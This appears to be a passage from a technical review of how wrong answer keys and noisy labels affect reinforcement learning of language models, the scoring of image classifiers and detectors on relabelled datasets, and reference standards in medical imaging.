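For example, suppose "24" is the majority answer on five successive passes, given by 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of eight rollouts. Its share rises from 0.375 to 0.75, and the fitted slope is 0.10 per pass. The method replaces the stored answer with "24", and correct rollouts then earn a reward instead of a penalty.

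When half the labels were wrong and active, the majority answer was right more than 90% of the time on questions that met both conditions and less than 70% of the time on the others. Dropping either condition made the replacement labels about 20 percentage points less accurate. The method selected more than 40% of the correctly labelled questions and more than 40% of the mislabelled ones, so it did more than confirm labels that were already right.

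The gains in the table are uneven. With active errors, the refined model scored higher when 50% of the labels were wrong than when 30% were, which probably reflects chance variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test at 50% with 4,000 problems, refinement raised the average by 3.6 points for active errors and 5.6 for inactive ones. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.2 points on mathematics with active errors and 0.3 with inactive ones, though it gained 7.2 points on the other subjects with active errors.

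The first condition also excludes some questions on which the model already exceeds its labels. If six of eight rollouts give the true answer on every pass, the slope is zero and the wrong key stays in place, because the method corrects a key only while the model's answers are becoming more consistent.

Some methods developed for image classifiers failed in this setting. One of them, small-loss selection, trains only on the examples the model fits best, on the theory that their labels are probably right. In reinforcement learning, the loss is also small when all rollouts for a question score the same, so the method selects questions the model can't learn from. With 50% active errors, it reduced the average score from 35.5% to 18.1%.

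### When the majority is wrong

Developers could discard the key and reward every rollout whose answer matches the majority answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one such method, TTRL, reached 36.9% on mathematics, slightly better than ordinary training with half the labels wrong. On the other subjects it reached 57.7%, compared with 53.9% for label refinement with active errors.

Rewards based on a majority vote can be more accurate than the vote itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a case in which only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. If the true answer is 24 and the majority answer is 48, a rollout that answers 30 gets no reward, just as it would with the correct key. Only rollouts that answer 24 or 48 get the wrong reward.

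This advantage shrinks as the model becomes more consistent, because more of its rollouts then match the wrong majority. In another run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting produced lasting improvements only in models specialized for mathematics. A general model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output that maximized agreement.

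How often a model gives an answer is some indication of whether the answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sampling 64 answers to each question. Very common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between caused much of the misleading reward. But training can still lose the correct answer when the most common one is wrong, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes.

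A limited number of reliable labels can help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes obtaining correct answers for the questions where they would change training most and using the model's own answers for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

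### The dispute over robustness

Some researchers have argued that wrong answer keys hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on answers that were supposed to be entirely wrong. By Zhu and Kang's summary, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, came within 5% of what it reached when trained on correct answers.

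Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" answers Shao and colleagues had collected from the model were correct. These answers did not match the reference, but some problems had several valid answers and only one in the key, and the matching program sometimes failed to recognize the same answer in another form. In a first sample of 20, 8 were correct.

Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset. They asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, used a mathematics program to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these, and had GPT-5 judge the answers that did not match. They also inspected samples by hand and found no errors by the judge in the last 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

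These discarded answers were correct, but the original comparison had recorded them as errors because they differed from the key. Anyone who builds a set of "wrong" answers by comparing a strong model's answers with an imperfect key risks making the same mistake.

After the cleaning, models trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on correct ones. On two high-school mathematics competitions, they scored 10.0 points lower (AIME) and 8.5 points lower (AMC). Zhu and Kang found a loss at every level of error they tested, growing from an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

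The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training, so it could easily reproduce them. It earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Its responses on AIME problems shrank from 1,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 932. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make and gives it less incentive to try anything else.

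The model trained on wrong answers did better than the untrained one when each had one attempt per problem. However, it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning the format. When the models had several attempts per problem, the one trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer than the untrained one. Training made it more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

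Random answers did even more damage. When the key for each problem was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most such keys should be inactive, but the few rollouts that match by luck get a very large advantage, which may explain the drop. With 16 rollouts per problem, as in these experiments, a single match has an advantage of +3.87, and no reward for good reasoning offsets it.

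### Gains from random rewards

The cleaning does not explain all of Shao and colleagues' results. They also assigned rewards at random, without any answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

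Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. Shao and colleagues attributed them to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are and does not extract useful information from the rewards.

Another possible explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then make the model more likely to reproduce memorized answers. A score on a benchmark older than the model is therefore weak evidence that training can work without a correct answer key.

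### Which models tolerate wrong keys

Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already making. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models performed about as well as they did with a correct key. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science kept their gains with up to 70% wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models trained on less familiar graph problems, got worse when 50% or more were wrong.

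These results are less at odds with Zhu and Kang's than they seem. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points at 10%, which other researchers could easily describe as staying close. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 initial attempts, so the model could already produce the correct answer to every problem.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer. Llama often reached the rewarded answer through steps that did not justify it, and it learned wrong keys almost as quickly as right ones. Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, but this did not prevent it from learning the wrong keys.

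They tested this explanation by further pretraining a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuning it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then improve during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning helped much less. A developer who cannot correct the key may therefore benefit from teaching the model to reason soundly before reinforcement learning.

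### Real annotation errors and attempted remedies

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that human annotators had made. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 text-to-SQL examples they had checked, once with the original queries and once with the corrected ones. They measured accuracy on a separately corrected test set. The models trained on the original queries were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

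On the mathematics data, with half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO:

- **Dr. GRPO** leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the example with six correct rollouts and two that match a wrong key, the advantages become −0.25 and +0.75, so the update still goes the wrong way.
- **DAPO** discards groups in which all rollouts score the same, and applies different clipping limits to increases and decreases in probability. It avoids wasting updates on inactive labels but keeps the active ones.
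- **TIS** also discards uniform groups, and corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model.
- **SAPO** adjusts the clipping to the advantages in each group.
- **PGFC** corrects the update using known rates of grading error.

None of the methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with correct keys. PGFC also did not consistently help on the text-to-SQL data, where it was 5.1% to 16.3% behind training on the corrected queries.

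The five methods have no information about which keys are wrong. An average error rate is useful if errors are random, but very different sets of questions can have the same average. Label refinement, which Zhu and Kang did not test, at least makes a separate decision for each question.

### The threshold for collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how inaccurate a grader can be before training makes a model worse. Let a be the probability that the grader rewards a correct rollout and b the probability that it rewards a wrong one. The difference is known as Youden's index:

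J = a − b

If rewards have mean q and standard deviation σ, correct rollouts have an average advantage of (a − q)/σ and wrong ones (b − q)/σ, a gap of J/σ. For example, a grader that accepts 70% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones has a J of 0.5. If half of the rollouts are correct, the average advantages are about +0.50 and −0.50.

In a simplified model of GRPO, the share p of wrong rollouts then changes at the rate:

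dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The other factors are positive or zero, so J alone determines the direction. The model improves if J is above 0, drifts without improving if J is 0, and gets worse if J is below 0. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and added errors to the rewards.

The paper's title refers to the prediction that, while J is positive, errors affect only how fast the model learns and not where learning ends. The delay can still be large. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong rollouts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so halving the share multiplies the total training time by about 1.4. If the grader sometimes rejects correct rollouts, the share eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, so halving it doubles the training time.

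Most real training stops long before this limit. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy in Rad and colleagues' experiments was 20.8% with a perfect grader. At a J of 0.3, it was 16.0% when the grader's errors were mostly rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when they were mostly rewarding wrong ones. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, even unlimited training might not reach the same accuracy.

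### Applying the threshold to answer keys

For an answer key, J can differ from question to question. It is 1 if the key is right and the matching program works. If the key is wrong, correct rollouts earn nothing, so a is 0 and J is −b, which is negative for an active label and zero for an inactive one. If the model learned each question separately, it would get worse on every question with an active wrong label, however few such questions there were.

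Because questions share the same weights, the average over all of them also matters. Suppose a share e of the keys are wrong, and a share m of the wrong rollouts on those questions match the key. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the average is:

J = (1 − e) − em

This reaches zero when e = 1/(1 + m). If all the wrong rollouts match the key, training should fail once half of the keys are wrong. If only a quarter of them match, it should fail once 80% of the keys are wrong. This rough calculation ignores how similar the questions are, but it suggests why models with scattered mistakes can tolerate a key that is mostly wrong.

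Experiments only partly support the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards on some questions, rewarding every wrong answer and no correct ones. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no questions reversed. At 50%, J is 0 and the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

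Zhu and Kang's model did better than predicted. All of their answer keys were wrong, so J could not be positive, yet the model's first-attempt accuracy rose slightly. The calculation treats rollouts only as right or wrong, but training also changes their format and style.

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement about robustness comes from comparing different kinds of error. Studies that found models robust often reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. The share of wrong answers in the key is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless developers also know how often the model's rollouts match those answers.

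### Answer thrashing

Wrong keys have also affected the training of large commercial models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example called "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between two answers while its language became increasingly agitated.

In the example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded 48 more highly. The model repeatedly worked out that the area was 24 and then wrote 48, even while remarking that it kept writing the wrong number. In its final response, it derived 24 correctly but gave 48 as the answer.

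Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems that had a wrong label in the model's training. In the triangle problem, its researchers traced the answer 48 back through the model's internal activity to a feature, or recognizable pattern of activity, that promoted "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem. A separate tool that describes internal activity in words indicated that the model had recognized a classic problem whose standard answer was 48. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorized the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning.

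The card reports no such behaviour in ordinary pilot use. It also does not report how often wrong labels led to thrashing, or how many wrong answers the model learned without visible conflict.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. The model usually recovered and gave the intended answer, but it sometimes gave up and returned something empty. Anthropic also revised its explanation of thrashing, because the model sometimes thrashed over things with no answer key, such as variable names in code. The broader cause appears to be memorized sequences, which include wrong answers.

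## What relabelled image datasets show

When researchers correct the labels of an image dataset, they can rescore the same models without changing anything else. In classification, rescoring has shown that some models are more accurate than the original labels. Results in object detection are more mixed, because the corrections also reveal objects that the models missed.

### ImageNet models that beat the original labels

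ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class, such as "passenger car", and asked people whether each picture contained one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three weaknesses of this procedure. Someone asked only about "passenger car" may accept that label for a picture of a school bus, although "school bus" is a separate class. Many pictures show several objects but have only one label. And a few classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

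Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures in four steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** They gathered the original label and the predictions of 19 models for each picture. Using 256 pictures labelled by five experts, they then chose six models whose suggestions covered 97.1% of the correct labels. This left an average of 7.4 candidates per picture.
2. **Set aside the easy pictures.** If every model agreed with the original label, they kept it. That left 24,889 pictures to review.
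3. **Ask people.** Five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present, with up to eight candidates on the screen at once.
4. **Combine the answers.** A statistical method estimated each worker's error rate and weighed the answers accordingly. Animals often require expert knowledge, so the original label counted as a sixth vote for them.

The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no accepted label. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's new labels.

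By this measure, several of the best models of 2020 were more accurate than the original labels. A combination of the three best models matched the original label on 89.0% of pictures and a new label on 91.2%. Beyer and colleagues also looked at pictures where a model disagreed with the original label and only one was right. The label was usually right when compared with early models, but the best recent models were right more often than the label.

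The same models had also learned which of several correct classes an ImageNet label was likely to name. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", a model that recognized everything and named one of the correct classes at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. Their answers were correct, but learning which class the label would name raised their scores without making them better at recognizing objects.

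Learning these habits may explain why later progress on ImageNet carried over less well to the new labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

### Expert review of the remaining mistakes

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake of a leading 3-billion-parameter model. The model matched 89.5% of ImageNet's original labels. It scored 96.3% on about 20,000 validation pictures for which earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

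Five reviewers examined these pictures, discussed their disagreements and looked up evidence. The model had called one yellow car a taxi, although only its colour suggested that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found photographs of the same type of taxi there. The paper's title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the model had called a bagel.

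The panel decided that about 44% of the apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was right or debatable, or the label was faulty. The corrections raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%, but they could hardly have lowered it, since the panel reviewed only the model's apparent mistakes.

More than half of the apparent mistakes were still real. The panel rated about 41% of these as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the classes. For example, the model had classified some pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. So even though the model was right on nearly 98% of pictures, when it disagreed with the label, the model was more likely to be wrong than the label.

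### Sharper outlines for COCO

Object detection adds the problem of deciding where an object ends. Segment Anything, a model released in 2023, draws a mask around whatever object a user indicates with a box or a few clicks. Singh and colleagues report that its developers (Kirillov and colleagues) asked people to compare its masks with those of ViTDet, a detector trained on COCO. People consistently rated Segment Anything's masks higher, but ViTDet had the higher average precision on COCO. ViTDet may have raised its score by learning the style of COCO's rather coarse outlines.

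Singh and colleagues used Segment Anything to make COCO-ReM, a corrected version of COCO's masks:

1. **Redraw the outlines.** They gave Segment Anything a box around each labelled object, then two points chosen at random from the area where its mask differed from the old one. They repeated this ten times and decided each pixel by majority vote.
2. **Check the results.** They inspected every redrawn mask in the validation set and corrected about 900 by guiding Segment Anything with further clicks.
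3. **Add missing objects.** Most came from LVIS, a later and more thorough set of labels for the same photographs. The rest were the objects that detectors had found and the researchers had accepted.
4. **Remove duplicates.** In 410 cases, two nearly identical masks covered the same area, often with different labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair. The researchers kept the mask with the better label.

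The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689. Singh and colleagues then rescored fifty detectors trained only on the old masks, and all fifty scored higher. The best, a version of OneFormer, rose from 52.0 to 59.7.

Most of the gain came at the strictest overlap thresholds. For the largest version of another detector, Mask2Former, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 73.8 on both sets of labels. At a threshold of 0.95, it rose from 4.7 on the old labels to 16.1 on the new ones. A precise mask often cannot overlap a crude one by 95%, so scoring against the old labels penalized detectors for outlining objects more accurately than the annotators had.

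The new masks also changed some rankings. Cascade ViTDet-L beat Mask2Former 50.0 to 49.7 on the old labels but lost 55.4 to 56.4 on the new ones. ViTDet predicts a box and then draws a mask inside it, while Mask2Former and OneFormer build their masks from features of the whole image. When Singh and colleagues compared examples, Mask2Former's outlines were sharper.

Scores rose in 69 of COCO's 80 categories, on average across four leading detectors, but fell in the other 11, including scissors and dining tables. The detectors often filled in the holes in scissors and counted the things on a table as part of it, as the old labels did. The detectors seem to have averaged out the random errors in hand-drawn outlines but learned the systematic ones.

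Better labels also helped in training. A ViTDet model trained on the corrected masks scored about as well as one three times its size trained on the old masks. Singh and colleagues corrected the training masks automatically and did not check them by hand. The corrected test masks came from much the same process, so the test may have favoured the model trained on corrected masks.

### Searching the photographs again

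Penquitt and colleagues instead asked people to search the photographs again for every visible object. They covered COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes, and Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. Their budget of 5,000 hours of paid annotation was not enough to relabel COCO's much larger training set.

They divided the work into small tasks:

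1. **Mark the objects.** For each class, three annotators in turn marked every object with a point. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing. The instructions told them to mark an object even if they were unsure.
2. **Draw the boxes.** An annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and a second one checked or corrected it.
3. **Name the objects.** At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Some objects received up to 44 answers.
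4. **Clean up.** Experts merged duplicate boxes, and a statistical correction reduced the annotators' bias towards the suggested class.

The share of answers for each class became a "soft label", which records how sure people were. An object counted as belonging to a class if that class received more than half of the answers. When scoring detectors, Penquitt and colleagues mainly used objects whose class received at least 80% of the answers, so that doubtful cases would not decide the result.

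Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects in COCO by 40.0%, from 36,781 to 51,487, and in KITTI by 60.0%, from 39,597 to 63,348. The increases were much smaller for Pascal VOC (8.6%) and Cityscapes (5.1%). In COCO, labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, apples from 239 to 1,186 and books from 1,161 to 3,218.

The original annotators had overlooked only some of these additions. COCO's rules allow a single "crowd" region for a dense group, but the new annotators boxed each member separately. Expert reviewers judged that 13.1% of visible objects were missing from the original labels. Adding those would increase the total by only about 15%, so much of the 40% probably reflects different rules for groups. Many of the additions were also tiny. Of 16,219 missing COCO objects, only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and had a class that at least 80% of the answers supported.

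The new labels also contain errors. The experts estimated that these labels still omitted 6.1% of visible objects in COCO and 11.6% in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues also reviewed 3,057 COCO boxes that appeared only in the original labels, and accepted two-thirds of them as objects the new labels should have included. About 4% of the class names were clearly wrong in both the original and the new COCO labels, with no significant difference between them.

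### Stable rankings on COCO, a reversal on KITTI

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels. The table gives average precision for boxes.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
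| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

On COCO, every detector scored lower on the new labels, but the ranking hardly changed. YOLOv8-L passed RT-DETR-L, and YOLO-World passed Faster R-CNN.

On KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first, while RT-DETR-L lost almost two-thirds of its score. RT-DETR-L and the two other detectors with large losses had trained on KITTI's original labels. Penquitt and colleagues tested Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT, which can look for any object a user names, without training them on KITTI.

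The original and new labels differ partly because the annotators followed different rules. KITTI's annotators marked some areas of each picture as "don't care" regions and labelled no objects there, while the new annotators labelled those areas too. The original labels omitted 5,339 objects in the validation pictures, but only 1,717 of them were outside the "don't care" regions. A detector trained on the original labels had no examples of objects in these regions and may have learned to treat such objects as background. When it is scored against the new labels, it loses credit for every one it misses.

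The regions cannot explain the whole reversal, because scores on large objects also reversed, and few of the missing objects were large. RT-DETR-L's score on large objects fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two groups of annotators also placed many boxes differently and sometimes disagreed about classes. For example, the number of people labelled as seated in the validation pictures rose from 40 to 229. Average precision gives each of KITTI's seven classes equal weight, so a change in a rare class can affect the score as much as a change in cars.

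Penquitt and colleagues then trained the three specialized detectors on the new KITTI labels. Their scores rose by 27.5 to 34.1 points on the new labels and fell by 36.3 to 44.0 points on the original ones. Each detector did best on the kind of labels it had trained on, so neither set allows a fair comparison of detectors trained on different labels. The researchers suggest comparing them on a third set of labels or a separate task.

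They take the gains of the detectors not trained on KITTI as a sign that the new labels are better, since training had not biased these detectors toward either set. The gains are reasonable evidence about the labels, but weaker evidence that Grounding DINO detects objects in street scenes better than RT-DETR-L, because RT-DETR-L had learned labelling rules that the new test no longer used.

### Why COCO scores rose in one study and fell in the other

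Every detector's score rose when Singh and colleagues corrected COCO's labels, but every score fell when Penquitt and colleagues corrected them. The two studies used different detectors, measured different things and made different kinds of correction.

Singh and colleagues scored the masks of four leading detectors against successive versions of their labels. The average score was 49.6 on the original masks. Redrawing the outlines raised it to 57.3, but importing the missing objects from LVIS lowered it to 55.6, and the final version gave 55.5. The whole gain therefore came from sharper outlines. Penquitt and colleagues scored only boxes, which cannot benefit from a more precise outline inside the box, and they added nearly four times as many objects as Singh and colleagues did.

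Adding missing objects to the labels can lower a detector's score even when it turns some apparent false positives into correct detections. Suppose annotators labelled ten objects in a photograph, and a detector reports ten, eight of which match the labels. Its precision and recall are both 80%. New annotators then find four more objects, one of which the detector had already reported. The detector's precision rises to 90%, because nine of its ten reports are now correct, but its recall falls to 9/14, or 64%, because it missed the other three new objects.

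The scores for objects of different sizes support this explanation. On COCO, Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 40.1 to 28.0 for small objects but rose from 72.6 to 72.9 for large ones. The other detectors also lost far more on small objects than on large ones. Singh and colleagues offer another reason for the small drop in their own study: COCO's average precision tends to be higher on smaller test sets.

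A detector can find some objects that the annotators missed without being more thorough than they were overall. Beyer and colleagues scored ImageNet's original labels as if they were a model's predictions, so they could compare the labels directly with models. The COCO studies compared detectors with each other, so their results do not show whether any detector exceeds the original labels overall.

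### How many unmatched detections are label errors

Penquitt and colleagues also used their new labels to test ways of finding errors in the old ones. The simplest method was to review every Grounding DINO detection that matched no original label, including those with a confidence as low as 0.01. Only 0.4% to 2.1% of these detections pointed to a real label error, such as a missing object or a badly placed box.

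Most of these detections had very low confidence, so sorting them by confidence helps a great deal. The table compares reviewing every unmatched detection with reviewing only those above a confidence threshold. For each dataset, Penquitt and colleagues used the threshold that best balanced avoiding false alarms with finding label errors.

| Dataset | Label errors among all unmatched detections | Label errors among confident ones | Share of all label errors found by reviewing the confident ones |
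|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2.1% | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| KITTI | 1.8% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 0.4% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 28.1% | 43.8% |

On COCO, a reviewer would need to check about 48 unmatched detections to find one label error, but fewer than three if they checked only the confident ones. In practice, they would probably need to check somewhat more, because choosing the best confidence threshold requires knowing which detections are label errors.

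On three of the four datasets, even the confident detections were more often false alarms than label errors. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues looked for missing objects, they accepted about 42% of the confident masks they checked. A grader that rewarded every confident deviation would therefore reward many mistakes.

Three methods designed to find label errors did worse than sorting detections by confidence. Developers had tested such methods mainly on artificial errors, which seem easier to find than real ones. One of the three methods, MetaDetect, trains a second model to predict whether a detection is correct. But it did better than sorting by confidence on three datasets when Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger, clearly identifiable objects. With that restriction, 35.6% of the detections it selected on KITTI were real label errors, compared with 20.4% for sorting by confidence.

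### Annotators tend to accept suggestions

Penquitt and colleagues measured how much a suggested class sways annotators by having 11 of them classify the same objects with and without the suggestion. They used 1,000 objects from each dataset, or from each of COCO's broader categories. In the version without suggestions, they mixed objects of all classes so that annotators could not fall into a habit of giving the same answer.

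Suggesting a class raised its average share of the answers most for COCO's kitchen objects, by 16.8 points. For accessories such as handbags and backpacks, the share rose from 77.2% to 91.4%. It rose by about 7 points on Pascal VOC and 6 on Cityscapes, but fell slightly for COCO's people and for KITTI. Suggestions seem to matter most when objects are easy to confuse, such as cups and bowls.

Classifying objects without suggestions took about twice as long, so the researchers did it only for these samples and used the results to adjust the other labels. For kitchen objects, the adjustment multiplies the suggested class's share by 0.3 and rescales all the shares to add up to 1. If ten annotators accept the suggestion "cup" and one chooses "bowl", the share for "cup" falls from 10/11, or 91%, to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A unanimous answer stays at 100%, so this adjustment cannot correct a suggestion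 that everyone wrongly accepts.

In this study, the suggestions came from other annotators. If suggestions come from a model, the same tendency could make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Whether labels made with models favour models

Models helped make some of the new labels, so those labels might favour models over the original annotators. For ImageNet, Beyer and colleagues let models propose candidate labels, but the original label was always among the candidates. Workers also saw several candidates together, which should reduce the influence of any one suggestion, although the researchers did not measure this.

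Labels drawn from older models' predictions can also count a newer model's correct answers as mistakes, because nobody has reviewed those answers. Vasudevan and colleagues started from labels made in a similar way, by experts judging the predictions of 70 earlier models. Of the 676 apparent mistakes they reviewed, 221 were predictions that none of those models had made. The panel decided that in 140 of these 221 cases the new prediction was right or the existing label was wrong.

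The objection is stronger for COCO-ReM, because Segment Anything drew the masks. People checked every mask in the validation set, but they may have accepted features of Segment Anything's style that a person drawing from scratch would not have produced. A detector with a similar style would then have an advantage. The human ratings support the quality of Segment Anything's masks, but they do not show that Mask2Former's masks are better than ViTDet's. The evidence for that is Singh and colleagues' own comparison of examples. The objects that detectors added to COCO-ReM are less of a concern. They came from ViTDet models, so they should have favoured other ViTDet models, yet those models lost ground to Mask2Former.

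Penquitt and colleagues had people find the objects, draw the boxes and choose the classes, so their results for COCO and KITTI do not depend on a model's suggestions. However, the annotators influenced each other.

POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO photographs, provides another test of the objection. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people agree on a new answer to each question. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been labelled "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Several pictures showed something similar to the object, such as a scooter instead of a motorcycle. Of the questions originally labelled "no", only 1.7% were labelled wrongly and 4.3% were ambiguous.

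Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong reference answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models, ranking them by F1, which combines precision and recall. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The two models' original scores were only 1.4 points apart, so fairly small changes could move them several places.

The smaller model had benefited from the errors because it answered "yes" more readily. On the version of POPE with questions about randomly chosen absent objects, it had 60 false positives before the correction and 111 afterwards. At least 51 of its "yes" answers had therefore been counted as correct because they matched a wrong label. By the same calculation, the larger model had at least 21 such answers. Under the original labels, the larger model had been marked wrong for correctly answering "no"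 to questions where the smaller one made the same mistake as the annotators.

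## Medical imaging, where a better reference sometimes arrives later

Researchers correcting an ordinary image dataset can usually only look at the same picture again, but doctors can often ask a panel to discuss a difficult scan, examine a tissue sample, order a more accurate test, or wait to see whether the patient becomes ill. These later answers can show whether a model that disagreed with a label was right.

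In medical studies, being more accurate than the labels is easy to confuse with being more accurate than the doctors who interpret the same images. The two are nearly the same if the labels are doctors' readings. But if the labels are biopsy results, a model can be more accurate than every doctor and still less accurate than its labels.

### How far single readers disagree

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which the agreement between graders had a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

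Krause and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs separately and then settle their disagreements together. Judged by the final grades, each specialist alone had detected 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease (sensitivity, or recall) and correctly passed about 99% of the other photographs (specificity). One specialist's grades would therefore miss about a fifth to a quarter of these cases but raise very few false alarms.

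Readers also disagree about lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) used 888 CT scans that four radiologists had marked. Each radiologist first worked alone, then saw the others' marks and could change their own. Even so, all four marked only 777 of the 2,290 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one of them had marked.

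These figures imply that an average reader marked about 1,460 nodules. If one such reader had supplied the labels, a detector that found all 2,290 would have had more than 800 apparent false positives. Some would have been real errors, but others would have been nodules that the reader missed. Labels extracted automatically from a written report have the same weakness, because the report usually records one reader's opinion.

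### Panels that discuss their disagreements

Adjudication is a new decision on a disputed case by reviewers with more time, evidence or expertise. In Krause and colleagues' study, the three specialists discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

The discussions changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, raising it for 97 and lowering it for 16. The majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease and graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. Scoring against the majority vote would have penalized a model for grading these cases correctly, as Kofler and colleagues' idea of peak ground truth implies.

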